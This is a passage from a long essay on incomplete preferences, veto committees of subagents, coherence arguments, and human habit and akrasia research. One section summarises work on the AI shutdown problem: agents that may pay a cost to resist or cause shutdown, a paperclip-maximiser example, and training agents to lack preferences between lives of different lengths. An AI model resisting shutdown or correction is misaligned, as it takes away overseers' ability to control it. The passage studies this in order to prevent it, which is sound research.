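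This works for any finite set of options whose arrows form no cycles. If the agent has no preference between A and B, we can add an arrow from A to B without creating a cycle. A cycle would need a path of arrows from B back to A, and then the agent would already prefer A to B. So at least one complete ranking that fits the original arrows puts B above A, and by the same reasoning at least one puts A above B. If the committee has a member for every complete ranking that fits the original arrows, it will refuse to trade A for B or B for A.

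Such a committee usually has more members than it needs. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of rankings, one per member, that can produce those preferences when every member has a veto. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced this measure in 1941, long before anyone applied it to subagents. An agent with a complete ranking has order dimension 1, and the diner has order dimension 2.

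If olives are a third possible topping, there are eight possible pizzas. Suppose the diner always wants to add a topping but never wants to give one up. A committee of three can represent him, with one member for each topping who cares only whether that topping is on the pizza.

Two members would not be enough. The diner won't swap olives alone for pepperoni and mushroom together, so some member must rank olives above that pair. Likewise, some member must rank pepperoni above mushroom and olives together, and some member must rank mushroom above pepperoni and olives together. Suppose one member held both of these last two rankings. He would have to rank pepperoni above mushroom and olives together, that pair above mushroom alone, mushroom alone above pepperoni and olives together, and that pair above pepperoni alone. This would put pepperoni above itself, so he can't hold both rankings. The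 same argument applies to any two of the three rankings, so the committee needs three members. If there are infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many.

Wentworth didn't deal with uncertainty, which he called a wide-open problem. He conjectured that a committee whose members each have their own probabilities and utilities could represent any agent that nobody can exploit. Statisticians and economists had already proved related results. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) describes several ways to represent such preferences under uncertainty. Aumann, and later Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, used a set of utility functions with agreed probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane used a set of pairs of a probability distribution and a utility function. The agent considers one gamble at least as good as another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under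 every member of the set.

Nau shows that if we drop completeness from a standard list of axioms, then unlike Wentworth's members, some members may value a prize differently depending on the circumstances in which they receive it, as someone might value an umbrella more in the rain. The usual axiom against this guarantees only that at least one member separates beliefs from values. Representing the agent entirely by such members requires a stronger axiom. These theorems concern preferences at one moment, so they don't settle Wentworth's conjecture about what happens to an agent over a series of trades.

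### Where the agent has been

Wentworth thought gaps in preferences were important because some agents' preferences depend on their history. His example was a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. Someone who records only which city he prefers, and not where he came from, will think he contradicts himself.

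Wentworth's remedy is to count New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as two different states. The traveller can't get directly from one to the other, so he never has to choose between them, and we can represent this as a gap in his preferences. The information that distinguishes the two states is hidden from an observer who sees only which city he is in.

In a market, the hidden information is who owns what. Suppose tea and coffee each cost £1 a packet. Alice always spends two-thirds of her money on tea and the rest on coffee, and Bob does the reverse. They start with £150 each and bet £90 on the weather. If Alice wins, she has £240 and buys 160 packets of tea, while Bob has £60 and buys 20. Together they have 180 packets of tea and 120 of coffee. If Bob wins, they have 120 packets of tea and 180 of coffee, although the prices and their total wealth are the same.

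Suppose an outsider offers to swap 60 packets of whichever good they have more of for 60 of the other, plus one extra packet. They will refuse no matter who won the bet, because at least one of them would be worse off however they shared out the goods. So the market keeps the mix it has, as the diner keeps his pizza. The winner also won't give back the money just to change the market's distribution of wealth. When no single utility function describes a market's behaviour, economists say that the market has no representative agent.

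Competition selects against wasteful systems, but not against systems merely because their preferences depend on their past. Wentworth therefore expects veto committees to describe many real systems better than single utility functions do.

However, splitting states can make even incoherent preferences look coherent. As with Ngo's point about travellers who care about their route, if every difference in history creates a new state, even the pizza eater's preferences contain no cycle. The market example is more convincing because we can find out how much money Alice and Bob have without watching what the market does.

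### Does the committee exist?

One reader worried that the argument reached its conclusion too easily, because people who say the mind contains subagents usually mean more than that its preferences have gaps but no cycles.

Wentworth replied that the absence of cycles is already a serious constraint, because most possible patterns of preference contain them. He also conjectured that evolution would rarely produce behaviour like a committee's without producing an actual committee. If an organism consists of subagents with vetoes, a mutation that changes one of them leaves a committee whose preferences still contain no cycles. But if some other mechanism produces the same behaviour, almost any mutation could introduce a cycle.

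This is a reason to look for subagents, but the representation itself is not evidence of them. The behaviour requires only a rule of keeping what you have unless something else is better, and a machine could follow that rule with a single list of approved swaps. Even if there were a committee, we couldn't identify its members from its behaviour. The diner would make the same choices whether his two members each had a complete ranking of the four pizzas, or one cared only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom.

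Unanimity also seems a strange rule for a brain. In the discussion of *Why Subagents?*, one reader suggested that a majority or plurality of subagents would be more likely to decide what a person attends to. Another answered that a decision can look unanimous if we count only the subagents strong enough to block it. That is plausible, but then the committee's membership changes from one decision to the next, and the theorem requires a fixed committee.

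### An offer that both members refuse

Wentworth changed his mind about vetoes because of an argument from Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. Soares accepted that nobody can drain money from a veto committee, but pointed out that it may turn down free gains.

Suppose an outsider makes Alice and Bob two offers. The first would take a packet of tea from Alice and give Bob two packets of coffee. The second would give Alice three packets of tea and take two packets of coffee from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so they gain nothing. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more packets of tea and Bob would have as much coffee as before. She could then give him one of her packets, and they would both be better off.

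*Why Not Subagents?* turns this into a general argument, using two people who have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John will veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David will veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

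Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy instead, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni instead. If they use their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. David's expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they both promise beforehand not to use their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David now expects 2.5 and John expects 2.

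Each of them would still like to break the promise:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only John gives his up | 3 | 1 |
| Only David gives his up | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both give theirs up | 2.5 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever John does, David gains 0.5 by keeping his veto, and the same is true for John. They therefore need a contract that still binds them after they learn which offer they have received.

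### Giving up a veto one time in three

Now suppose the offer of pepperoni is three times as likely as the offer of anchovy. If both use their vetoes, David expects

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3 = 2.5,

and John expects 1.25. If neither uses his veto, David expects

1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 2 = 2.25.

John's expected utility rises to 2.5, but David won't sign, because he would have to make a sacrifice three times as often as John.

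Wentworth and Lorell solve this by leaving part of the contract to chance. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives his up only with probability 1/3. David then expects

1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × (2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2) = 2.75,

and John expects

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3) = 1.5.

Each of them gains 0.25. The probability of 1/3 works because it leaves the overall chance of anchovy at 3/4, where it was before the contract. The contract changes only the remaining 1/4, from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer. If the offer of anchovy were three times as likely, David would give up his veto for certain and John would give his up with probability 1/3.

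The general claim covers any case like the collector's, in which the committee prefers state B to state A but has no preference between a third state C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete.

The contract makes the committee willing to move from A to C with one probability and from C to B with another. Increasing the first probability makes C more common and increasing the second makes it less common, so the members can choose the two probabilities to keep C exactly as common as before. The only overall effect is then to replace some of A with B.

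If no such three states exist, a utility function can describe the committee. Suppose it has no preference between A and C, but prefers B to A. It must then have a preference between B and C, or its preferences among the three states would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer C to B, because it would then prefer C to A. So it prefers B to C. The same reasoning shows that anything worse than A is worse than C. A and C therefore rank equally, and we can give them the same utility.

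Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee with strongly incomplete preferences is unstable, because its members can all gain by signing another contract. They will stop signing contracts only when a utility function describes what the committee does.

### When there is no deal

Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, if so, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts and keeping a share of the gains. They suspect that most of the work would be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people. Firms sometimes make such deals, for example when they pay workers to accept a new tool that the workers could block. But the argument has several gaps, which may explain why such deals are not more common.

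The members may disagree about which offers are likely. Suppose David thinks that an offer of pepperoni is three times as likely as an offer of anchovy, and John thinks the reverse. Each believes that he will usually be the one making the sacrifice. David will sign only if John's probability of giving up his veto is more than 1.5 times David's, and John will sign only if the reverse is true, so no contract of this kind can satisfy both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the members might use bets or insurance instead, as Critch's cake owners did.

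The members may also fail to agree on how to divide the gain. When the two offers are equally likely, David would like John always to give up his veto while David gives up his own only slightly more than half the time. That would raise David's expected utility by almost 0.75 and John's by almost nothing. John would prefer the opposite arrangement. If each holds out for the contract he prefers, they may end up with none. The essay assumes that bargaining doesn't break down this way, and it doesn't specify which contract the members will choose.

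A more awkward gap is that David and John compare only the pizza they have with the one on offer when they trade, yet they sign the contract because of offers they expect later. Wentworth and Lorell think this could describe a system whose preferences come from a far-sighted designer or from evolution.

If the members also look ahead while trading, their vetoes no longer depend only on which toppings they like. Suppose many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom ones. David and John will then both want a mushroom pizza to trade, although neither likes it much. The mushroom pizza becomes less valuable as trading time runs out, so the contract has to specify what they will do at each moment instead of giving them one fixed ranking.

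An agent also would not want to fill some gaps in its preferences. One critic imagined a man who has no preference today between the children he might have. Once he has a child, he will refuse to exchange the child for another, even with some money added. He would now refuse a pill that would make him willing to accept the exchange. His attachment is not a missed opportunity, because by his present standards it would be terrible to give up an existing child. The argument for contracts assumes that how the agent reached a state doesn't affect how good the state is.

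### Thornley's reply

Thornley accepts that the contract helps David and John, but he thinks this is an objection only to their short-sighted way of using vetoes. Suppose they have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy, and then pepperoni if they accept. Under the short-sighted rule, John blocks the anchovy, so they keep the mushroom even though they both prefer pepperoni and could have had it.

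Thornley's rule from the discussion of money pumps also has a forward-looking version: an agent should never follow a series of trades if another available series leads to something it prefers. This rules out ending up with mushroom, because the agent prefers pepperoni and can get it. The agent accepts the anchovy and may keep it or trade it for pepperoni. It avoids the dominated strategy without forming a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

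This answer works better for a single agent with a gap in its preferences than for two people. If David and John follow the rule, John could end up with anchovy, which he likes less than the mushroom he gave up. It would therefore be sensible for John to ask David for a contract in which David promises to accept the pepperoni.

Wentworth objected that an agent rarely knows which offers are coming. Thornley replied that it only needs to assign them probabilities. Suppose David and John have mushroom and are offered anchovy, with a 60% chance of a later pepperoni offer. If they plan to accept every offer, David expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and John expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Keeping the mushroom would give David 1 and John 2, which is worse for both, so the rule forbids it. If the chance of pepperoni were 30%, John would expect 1.6 from accepting, and keeping the mushroom would be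 permissible.

Thornley then argues that an agent has no reason to complete its own preferences, whether or not it can see the better series of trades. If it can, it can follow his rule instead. If it can't, it doesn't know that it has missed anything. Only an outsider, such as a designer who knows what the agent will face, could have a reason to complete them. This conclusion is weaker than what people originally wanted coherence arguments to show, which was that capable agents would correct themselves.

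Even the designer may gain nothing. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B, and has no preference between them. It is equally likely that choosing B would have led to an improved version of A, or that choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the probability that it misses an improved version of what it chose is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

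Making it always choose A, or always choose B, doesn't change this. A fixed preference helps only if the designer expects one of the two situations more often than the other.

Wentworth suspected that examples like these depend on small, artificial sets of offers. In a larger world, where almost any trade might come up, a contract would have more opportunities to help. He also noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent is never worse off if it fills its gaps. Thornley conceded this. An agent that turns a gap into a preference will never choose anything it now considers worse, so it may have no reason to preserve the gap. Thornley called this a serious limitation. His reply therefore shows that an agent can keep its gaps without waste, but it doesn't show that the agent will keep them.

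### Agents that let people switch them off

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay because Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to make AI systems safer. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) describes the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proves that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent with complete preferences might be indifferent between a short life and a long one, but a slight improvement to the long one would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

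In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Suppose an agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short life with one paperclip and a 10% chance of a long life with three. If it spends some resources on resisting, it has a 10% chance of a short life with none and a 90% chance of a long life with two. Resisting gives it more paperclips on average, 1.8 instead of 1.2. But allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether its life is short or long, so an agent that ignores the probabilities of the two lengths will allow shutdown.

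If the agent filled its preference gaps between lives of different lengths, it could lose this protection. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* uses the pizza argument to warn that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. It also expresses doubt that a reward consisting of a single number could train an agent to have gaps. Thornley's method lowers the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length and prevents the agent from remembering its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose the length at random. Given his earlier concession, designers may also have to train the agent to keep its gaps.

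*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) describes an AI made of two subagents, one with its ordinary goal and one with the goal it should have after someone presses the button. Either subagent can veto any action, in which case the AI takes a default action. One critic asked whether the vetoes would prevent any long-term investment. Suppose an investment costs 1 unit now and returns 10 at every later step. A subagent that expects an immediate shutdown expects the cost but none of the returns, so it may veto the investment. A commenter on the proposal added that the vetoes don't determine how much bargaining power each subagent has, which was also unsettled for David and John.

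*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two concerns in a related way. In its shutdown game, preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

Gaps of this size can lead an agent to miss large gains. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues used Thornley's method to train simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose at random how long to keep going, and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had. In an example from Thorstad, an agent has two moves but can get three more by pressing a button. It will press the button only about half the time, no matter how many coins it could collect with the extra moves.

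Thorstad asks whether the protection is worth the lost coins, since he thinks existing arguments don't show that a machine about to cause a catastrophe would resist a clear request to stop. Thornley accepts the loss because he wants protection in case we fail to give machines good goals. They disagree partly about how likely that failure is, which can't be determined from the theory of incomplete preferences.

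### Would the committee switch?

Whether a veto committee meets the revision definition depends on which strategies its members can carry out. John's veto of a swap of mushroom for anchovy doesn't make the committee incoherent. The swap would be better for David but worse for John, so it isn't better by any standard they share.

The contract is better for both. If they recognise this and can enforce the contract, but still keep their vetoes, the committee is incoherent. If they can't enforce it, they are in the same position as Dan and Eve in the prisoner's dilemma, and the committee isn't refusing a strategy it could follow. If they never think beyond the offer in front of them, they meet the definition of coherence only because, like an incurious person, they don't recognise the better strategy.

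But a committee can keep some of its vetoes and still be coherent. Suppose David and John will only ever get offers to swap between mushroom and anchovy. Making anchovy more common helps David and hurts John, and making it less common does the reverse. No contract would improve things for both of them, so they can keep their gap forever without missing such an improvement.

Sotala argued that if one part of a mind blocks a change, the change is not better for the mind as a whole. This is right about John's veto if we consider that swap alone, but wrong about the two vetoes together. David and John can each have a good reason to block one change and still both be better off if they allowed both changes.

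## How would a mind made of subagents change its behaviour?

David and John each had a veto, so they changed pizzas only if both agreed. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala describes a mind whose subagents have unequal power. It adopts a new behaviour if the mind as a whole considers that behaviour likely enough to be better and no powerful subagent blocks it. The person also needs enough slack in her life to try it and see how it goes. Akrasia, in this account, is disagreement among subagents about what to do.

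### A planner and its protectors

Much of the model comes from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a school of psychotherapy developed by Richard Schwartz. IFS treats a person's conflicting feelings and urges as members of an inner family. Members called exiles carry memories of painful events. Managers keep the person away from anything that might bring those memories back. Firefighters stop the pain once it has started, for instance by making the person want to drink or watch television. Sotala calls both managers and firefighters "protectors". He adds a default planner, which looks for the best action and takes it unless a protector overrides the planner.

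Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) explains how such a system could arise in a robot without little people inside it. The robot learns by trial and error, but some errors could destroy it, so it keeps a permanent record of the situations that came before serious damage. A separate program, called a manager, learns which actions lead to those situations and blocks them. If the robot once burned its finger on a stove, its manager may keep it out of the kitchen.

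The robot's programs compete by voting. At each moment they propose thoughts or actions, and one proposal wins at random, with a probability proportional to its votes. The robot acts only if the same intention stays in place for several moments. Suppose it has to win three draws in a row, and the planner's proposal to make breakfast has two votes out of ten. The chance that it wins the next three draws is

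0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1%. With nine votes out of ten, the chance would be about 73%. A manager therefore doesn't need a formal veto, since it can stop an action by interrupting often enough. It can do this by voting for anything else, such as tidying the cupboards. The robot's record of its own behaviour includes the winning proposals but not where they came from, so it may put the missed breakfasts down to forgetfulness.

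Sotala's main human example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. One protector makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. As an adult he promises too much and has no time for himself, but refusing still feels dangerous. He develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask for something. He can't avoid everyone, so a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Eventually people stop asking him to do anything important.

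Each new protector deals with a problem that the earlier ones caused. Eric's planner might eventually have found a better solution, such as refusing politely, but it has no direct access to what the first protector is guarding against. Sotala thinks most people's minds have accumulated similar fixes, which work tolerably well but fail when the person's circumstances change, or when life is so stressful that each protector sets off another.

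Suppose a colleague asks Eric to work on Saturday. In Sotala's model, the strength of a part's bid depends on how likely the part thinks it is that an action is best, and on how much weight the mind gives to what the part cares about. To use invented numbers, suppose the planner is 90% sure that Eric should refuse and has a weight of 2, so it bids 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The protector sees only a 30% chance that refusing will end in disaster, but it has a weight of 10, so it bids 0.3 × 10 = 3. Eric says yes. More arguments for refusing won't help him, because even certainty would raise the planner's bid only to 2. For Eric to refuse, the protector's estimate would have to fall below 18%. IFS therapy tries to lower that estimate by returning to the original memory, so that Eric can see he no longer lives in his childhood home.

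If the weights never changed, the mind would maximise something like Harsanyi's weighted sum, and its preferences would be coherent. But Sotala lets the weights depend on the situation. Suppose the protector's weight is 10 when the colleague is standing in front of Eric and 2 when Eric is at home. On Thursday evening he pays a deposit for a weekend trip, and on Friday he agrees to work and loses the deposit. Like the man who didn't care about future Tuesdays, he makes choices that each suit him at the time but together waste his money.

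### Bids and the phone

Sotala's other case is someone who looks at social media whenever he is bored. He believes he was better off when his mind wandered and came up with ideas, but the urge grows until he gives in. He decides that when he is bored he will smile, attend to pleasant bodily sensations and then let his mind wander. At first he often picks up the phone without remembering the plan, so he may need several weeks of practice to notice the urge. Once he notices it, a goal-directed part of his mind can bid for the new response. If the new response feels better than the phone, it becomes stronger each time, until it wins without the goal-directed part's help.

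Sotala takes the model of bids to the basal ganglia from the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others. In this model, a strong bid also leads the basal ganglia to suppress its rivals. Sotala imagines velociraptors interrupting someone's meal. Until they arrive, the bid to keep eating wins and keeps the threat system suppressed. The sight of them makes the threat system's bid much stronger. The basal ganglia then suppress the eating system instead, and the person runs.

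This explains how one action can be selected without a central controller, but not whether the competing processes have goals, since a simple reflex could also send a bid.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that two controllers compete in this way. The goal-directed controller works out what an action would lead to, which is slow but takes account of new information at once. The habitual controller stores a value for each action, much as Wentworth's caches store results, and adjusts it with experience. These values are quick to use but slow to change. In Daw and his colleagues' model, the brain tracks how uncertain each controller's predictions are, and the controller with the less uncertain predictions determines the action.

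Suppose the goal-directed controller is typically wrong by 2 points, however much practice it gets, because long calculations introduce errors. The habitual controller is wrong by 6 points after ten attempts and by 1 after a thousand. The person will plan at first and act from habit later. Sotala suggests that the mind might weight all its parts this way, favouring those that have predicted best in similar situations. Critch's rule for the cake owners also moved weight towards whoever predicted better.

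The bored man also faces the kind of uncertainty that Sotala blames for stubborn habits. Looking at the phone usually does less for him than letting his mind wander, but now and then he finds an article that gives him a valuable idea. If he loses 1 point on nineteen looks out of twenty and gains 30 on the other, he gains 0.55 points per look on average. If he gains only 10 on the good look, he loses 0.45 on average. He might need months to find out which is true, and meanwhile it is reasonable to trust what has worked before.

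### Is a habit a subagent?

Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting out of habit or pursuing a goal. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with nausea. They return the rats to the lever but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new about the food. Rats that had moderate training press less than before, but rats trained for much longer keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

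This behaviour is hard to describe as a disagreement about what is best. The rat presses the lever in response to the lever and its surroundings, and can keep pressing even if no part of it values the food. If someone removed the lever, the habit would not make the rat look for another way to get the food. A habit in this strict sense is more like the office printer, which has no aims, than like the sales manager. Sotala says that he is drastically simplifying when he calls the phone habit a subagent.

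If people have many habits of this kind, a good deal of what looks like akrasia isn't disagreement among subagents. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported what seemed to be such habits in 31 people, who pressed keys to earn two snacks. One group trained for a day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In the final test, the group with more training was more inclined to keep pressing for that snack.

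*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to show that longer training makes people more habitual, two of which repeated Tricomi's experiment.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
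| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

All five attempts failed. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants. People then made 74% fewer of the presses that had become pointless, but only 2% fewer of those that still protected them. The amount of training made no significant difference. In the noise experiment, there was a hint of an effect after 48 trials, but not after 96. In the coin experiment, everyone practised some signals more than others, then learned that certain coins would now lose them points. Even with only a second to respond to each signal, they did about equally well with the signals they had practised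 most and least.

De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. Many participants kept pressing to some extent for snacks they no longer wanted, though longer training didn't increase this. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. In a diary study they cite, people took 66 days on average, and some took 254.

### Did they still want the reward?

Two other teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of longer training. Most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour after eating one of the snacks, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both teams suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit.

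*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later, or been too embarrassed to eat until they were full. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth money, and later told 107 students that one of the two would now reduce their pay. This time 71 students clearly changed their behaviour. Longer training seemed to make people less habitual, since 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days changed, compared with only 31 of the 55 who had trained for one.

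Students who found the spoiled reward less unpleasant also tended to adjust their behaviour less. The difference between their ratings of the two rewards had a correlation of 0.32 with how much they adjusted, and the data from Pool's and Gera's teams showed similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are too weak to explain every case, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had not planned the analyses in advance. But the results suggest that some of the people who seemed to be acting out of habit were pursuing something they wanted.

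### Habits that need a hurry

Habits are easier to detect when people have to respond quickly. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, in which participants learned to press a different key for each of four signals. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the signals. When participants had very little time to respond, those with more practice were more likely to press the old key. When participants had more than 600 milliseconds, the two groups did equally well.

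Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same 1,440 practice trials over six sessions. In the final test, both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. The 29 people in one group had to stop responding for a reward that had lost its value, and the 28 in the other had to use new responses for some of the signals. The researchers expected time pressure to bring out habits in both groups, but the two tests gave different results. Failure to hold back an old response may therefore not measure the same thing as failure to replace it.

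Other recent evidence on habits in humans is mixed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a test in which responding prevents the reward, and did not detect habit induction. By contrast, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that habits became stronger with longer training when people played a phone game in everyday life, but the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, although they had practised more. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, measured both kinds of control at once in 60 people, using practised sequences that sometimes matched the participant's goal and sometimes conflicted with it.

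A habit that someone can overcome in less than a second may explain why she reaches for her phone, but not why she is still scrolling half an hour later while telling herself to stop. Only the scrolling is akrasia in the full sense, because she knows she is acting against her own judgment.

Sotala also quotes Redgrave and colleagues' claim that stress makes behaviour more habitual. The evidence for this in people has weakened. An earlier study found that people under stress kept responding for food after eating their fill of it. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, when another team made the food taste bad instead, stressed and unstressed participants both rejected it. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* also found no shift towards habit after acute stress.

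### What therapy can show

Clinical evidence could support Sotala's protectors even if habits are not subagents, but there is little of it. Sotala, who finds IFS very helpful, wrote in 2019 that there was "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for it beyond a few preliminary studies. The Australian Psychological Society's *Internal family systems therapy* cites a more recent result, in which 92% of participants no longer met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder at a one-month follow-up. This is encouraging, but without trials that compare IFS with other treatments, we can't tell how many would have recovered without treatment or with a different one.

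Even if a therapy worked well, that would not prove that the parts exist. In the British Psychological Society's *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, a therapist describes usually approaching the protectors first, learning what they are guarding and negotiating permission to reach the exiles. Such a conversation might help because it lets a person examine a fear calmly, whether or not a protector exists.

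One reader of *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* suggested that the mind invents subagents when someone asks about them. Another replied that, if so, a model without subagents should work just as well and be simpler. This second reader used to find every serious project stressful, and trying to be kinder to himself made him feel worse. He decided the cause was a belief he hadn't noticed, that a serious goal requires stress. The belief makes predictions but doesn't pursue anything, so it isn't a subagent, and he could change it without negotiating with it.

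### Planners, doers and later selves

In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed that a person consists of a far-sighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. They compared the planner to a firm's owners, who have to get managers with other interests to do what they want. The planner can make the doers feel guilty about overspending or limit how much they can spend.

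One of their examples was the Christmas club, a savings account that held people's money until December and paid little interest. Someone with a single stable set of preferences would have no reason to accept both less interest and less access to her own money, but a planner who expects the doers to spend the money would. Ahmed's party guest had a similar reason for wanting her host to limit her to one glass of wine.

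The psychiatrist George Ainslie needs no parts that exist at the same time. He thinks that people's preferences reverse because of how they value delayed rewards. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A after a delay of D days has a present value of

V = A/(1 + kD),

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 0.2, and she can have either £60 in ten days or £100 in fifteen. The £60 is now worth 60/(1 + 2) = 20 to her, and the £100 is worth 100/(1 + 3) = 25, so she plans to wait for the £100. Ten days later, the £60 is available at once and is worth 60. The £100 is still five days away and is worth 100/(1 + 1) = 50, so she takes the £60. Her preference reversed two and a half days before the £60 became available, although she learned nothing new.

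This couldn't happen if a reward lost the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. The extra five days would then always reduce the value of the £100 by the same proportion relative to the £60, so she would prefer the same reward on every day.

Ainslie describes the person at different times as a series of selves who bargain with each other. Suppose she faces the same choice four times, ten days apart, and the first £60 is available now. If she takes the smaller reward every time, the four payments are worth

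60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 = 100.6

to her today. If she always waits, they are worth

50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 104.2.

She therefore prefers a rule of always waiting, even though she would take the £60 if she faced the choice only once. The rule works only if she believes that giving in today will lead her to give in later. Judged by her preferences today, she would do even better if she took the £60 now and her later selves all waited. Each later self is in the same position, so the selves face something like Dan and Eve's prisoner's dilemma. Any of them can undermine the rule by deciding that today is an exception.

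Reversals like this don't require a mind with distinct characters. In an experiment Ainslie reported in 1974, most pigeons took a small amount of food at once instead of waiting for a larger amount. But three of the ten learned to peck a different key earlier, which prevented the small reward from becoming available.

### One agent who acts against her judgement

Akrasia can occur without impatience. In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines getting comfortable in bed and then remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He considers his teeth and the sleep he might lose, and decides it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. Neither a short-sighted doer nor hyperbolic discounting easily explains this, because the benefit of brushing comes later. Sotala could say that a protector forced him to get up, and a psychologist could say that it was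 a habit.

Davidson's own explanation does not require the mind to have parts. He distinguishes the conditional judgement that staying in bed is better in light of all the reasons considered from the unconditional judgement that it is simply better. He thinks that people act on the unconditional judgement. Someone can reach the conditional judgement and still fail to draw the unconditional one from it, which is irrational but not contradictory. In 1982 Davidson did allow that the mind has divisions, because a desire can make someone ignore his own best judgement without giving him any reason to ignore it, but he denied that each division had to be a little agent.

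Richard Holton, another philosopher, distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will. In his view, a weak-willed person too readily abandons a resolution she made to resist a temptation she expected. Suppose a woman resolves on Monday not to use her phone in the evenings. On Thursday she is bored, decides that one look would do no harm, and picks it up. The temptation has changed her judgement, so at that moment she isn't acting against it.

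This is awkward for the revision definition of coherence, under which an agent should switch when she recognises a better strategy. The woman thinks she has recognised one. She can still count as incoherent if looking at the phone is actually worse for her goals, because she was then mistaken about which strategy is better and abandoned the one she knew to be good. But at the time, she may be unable to tell recognising a better strategy from being tempted. If so, she would do better to stick to some of her resolutions without reconsidering them.

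### When would a failure to switch count as incoherent?

Sotala explains a failure to switch by the judgement of the mind as a whole, which raises the same problem as explaining it by hidden costs. If we learn about that judgement only from what people do, nothing they do could prove him wrong. We could explain Eric's refusal to work on Saturday by giving the planner the stronger bid, or his agreement by giving it to the protector.

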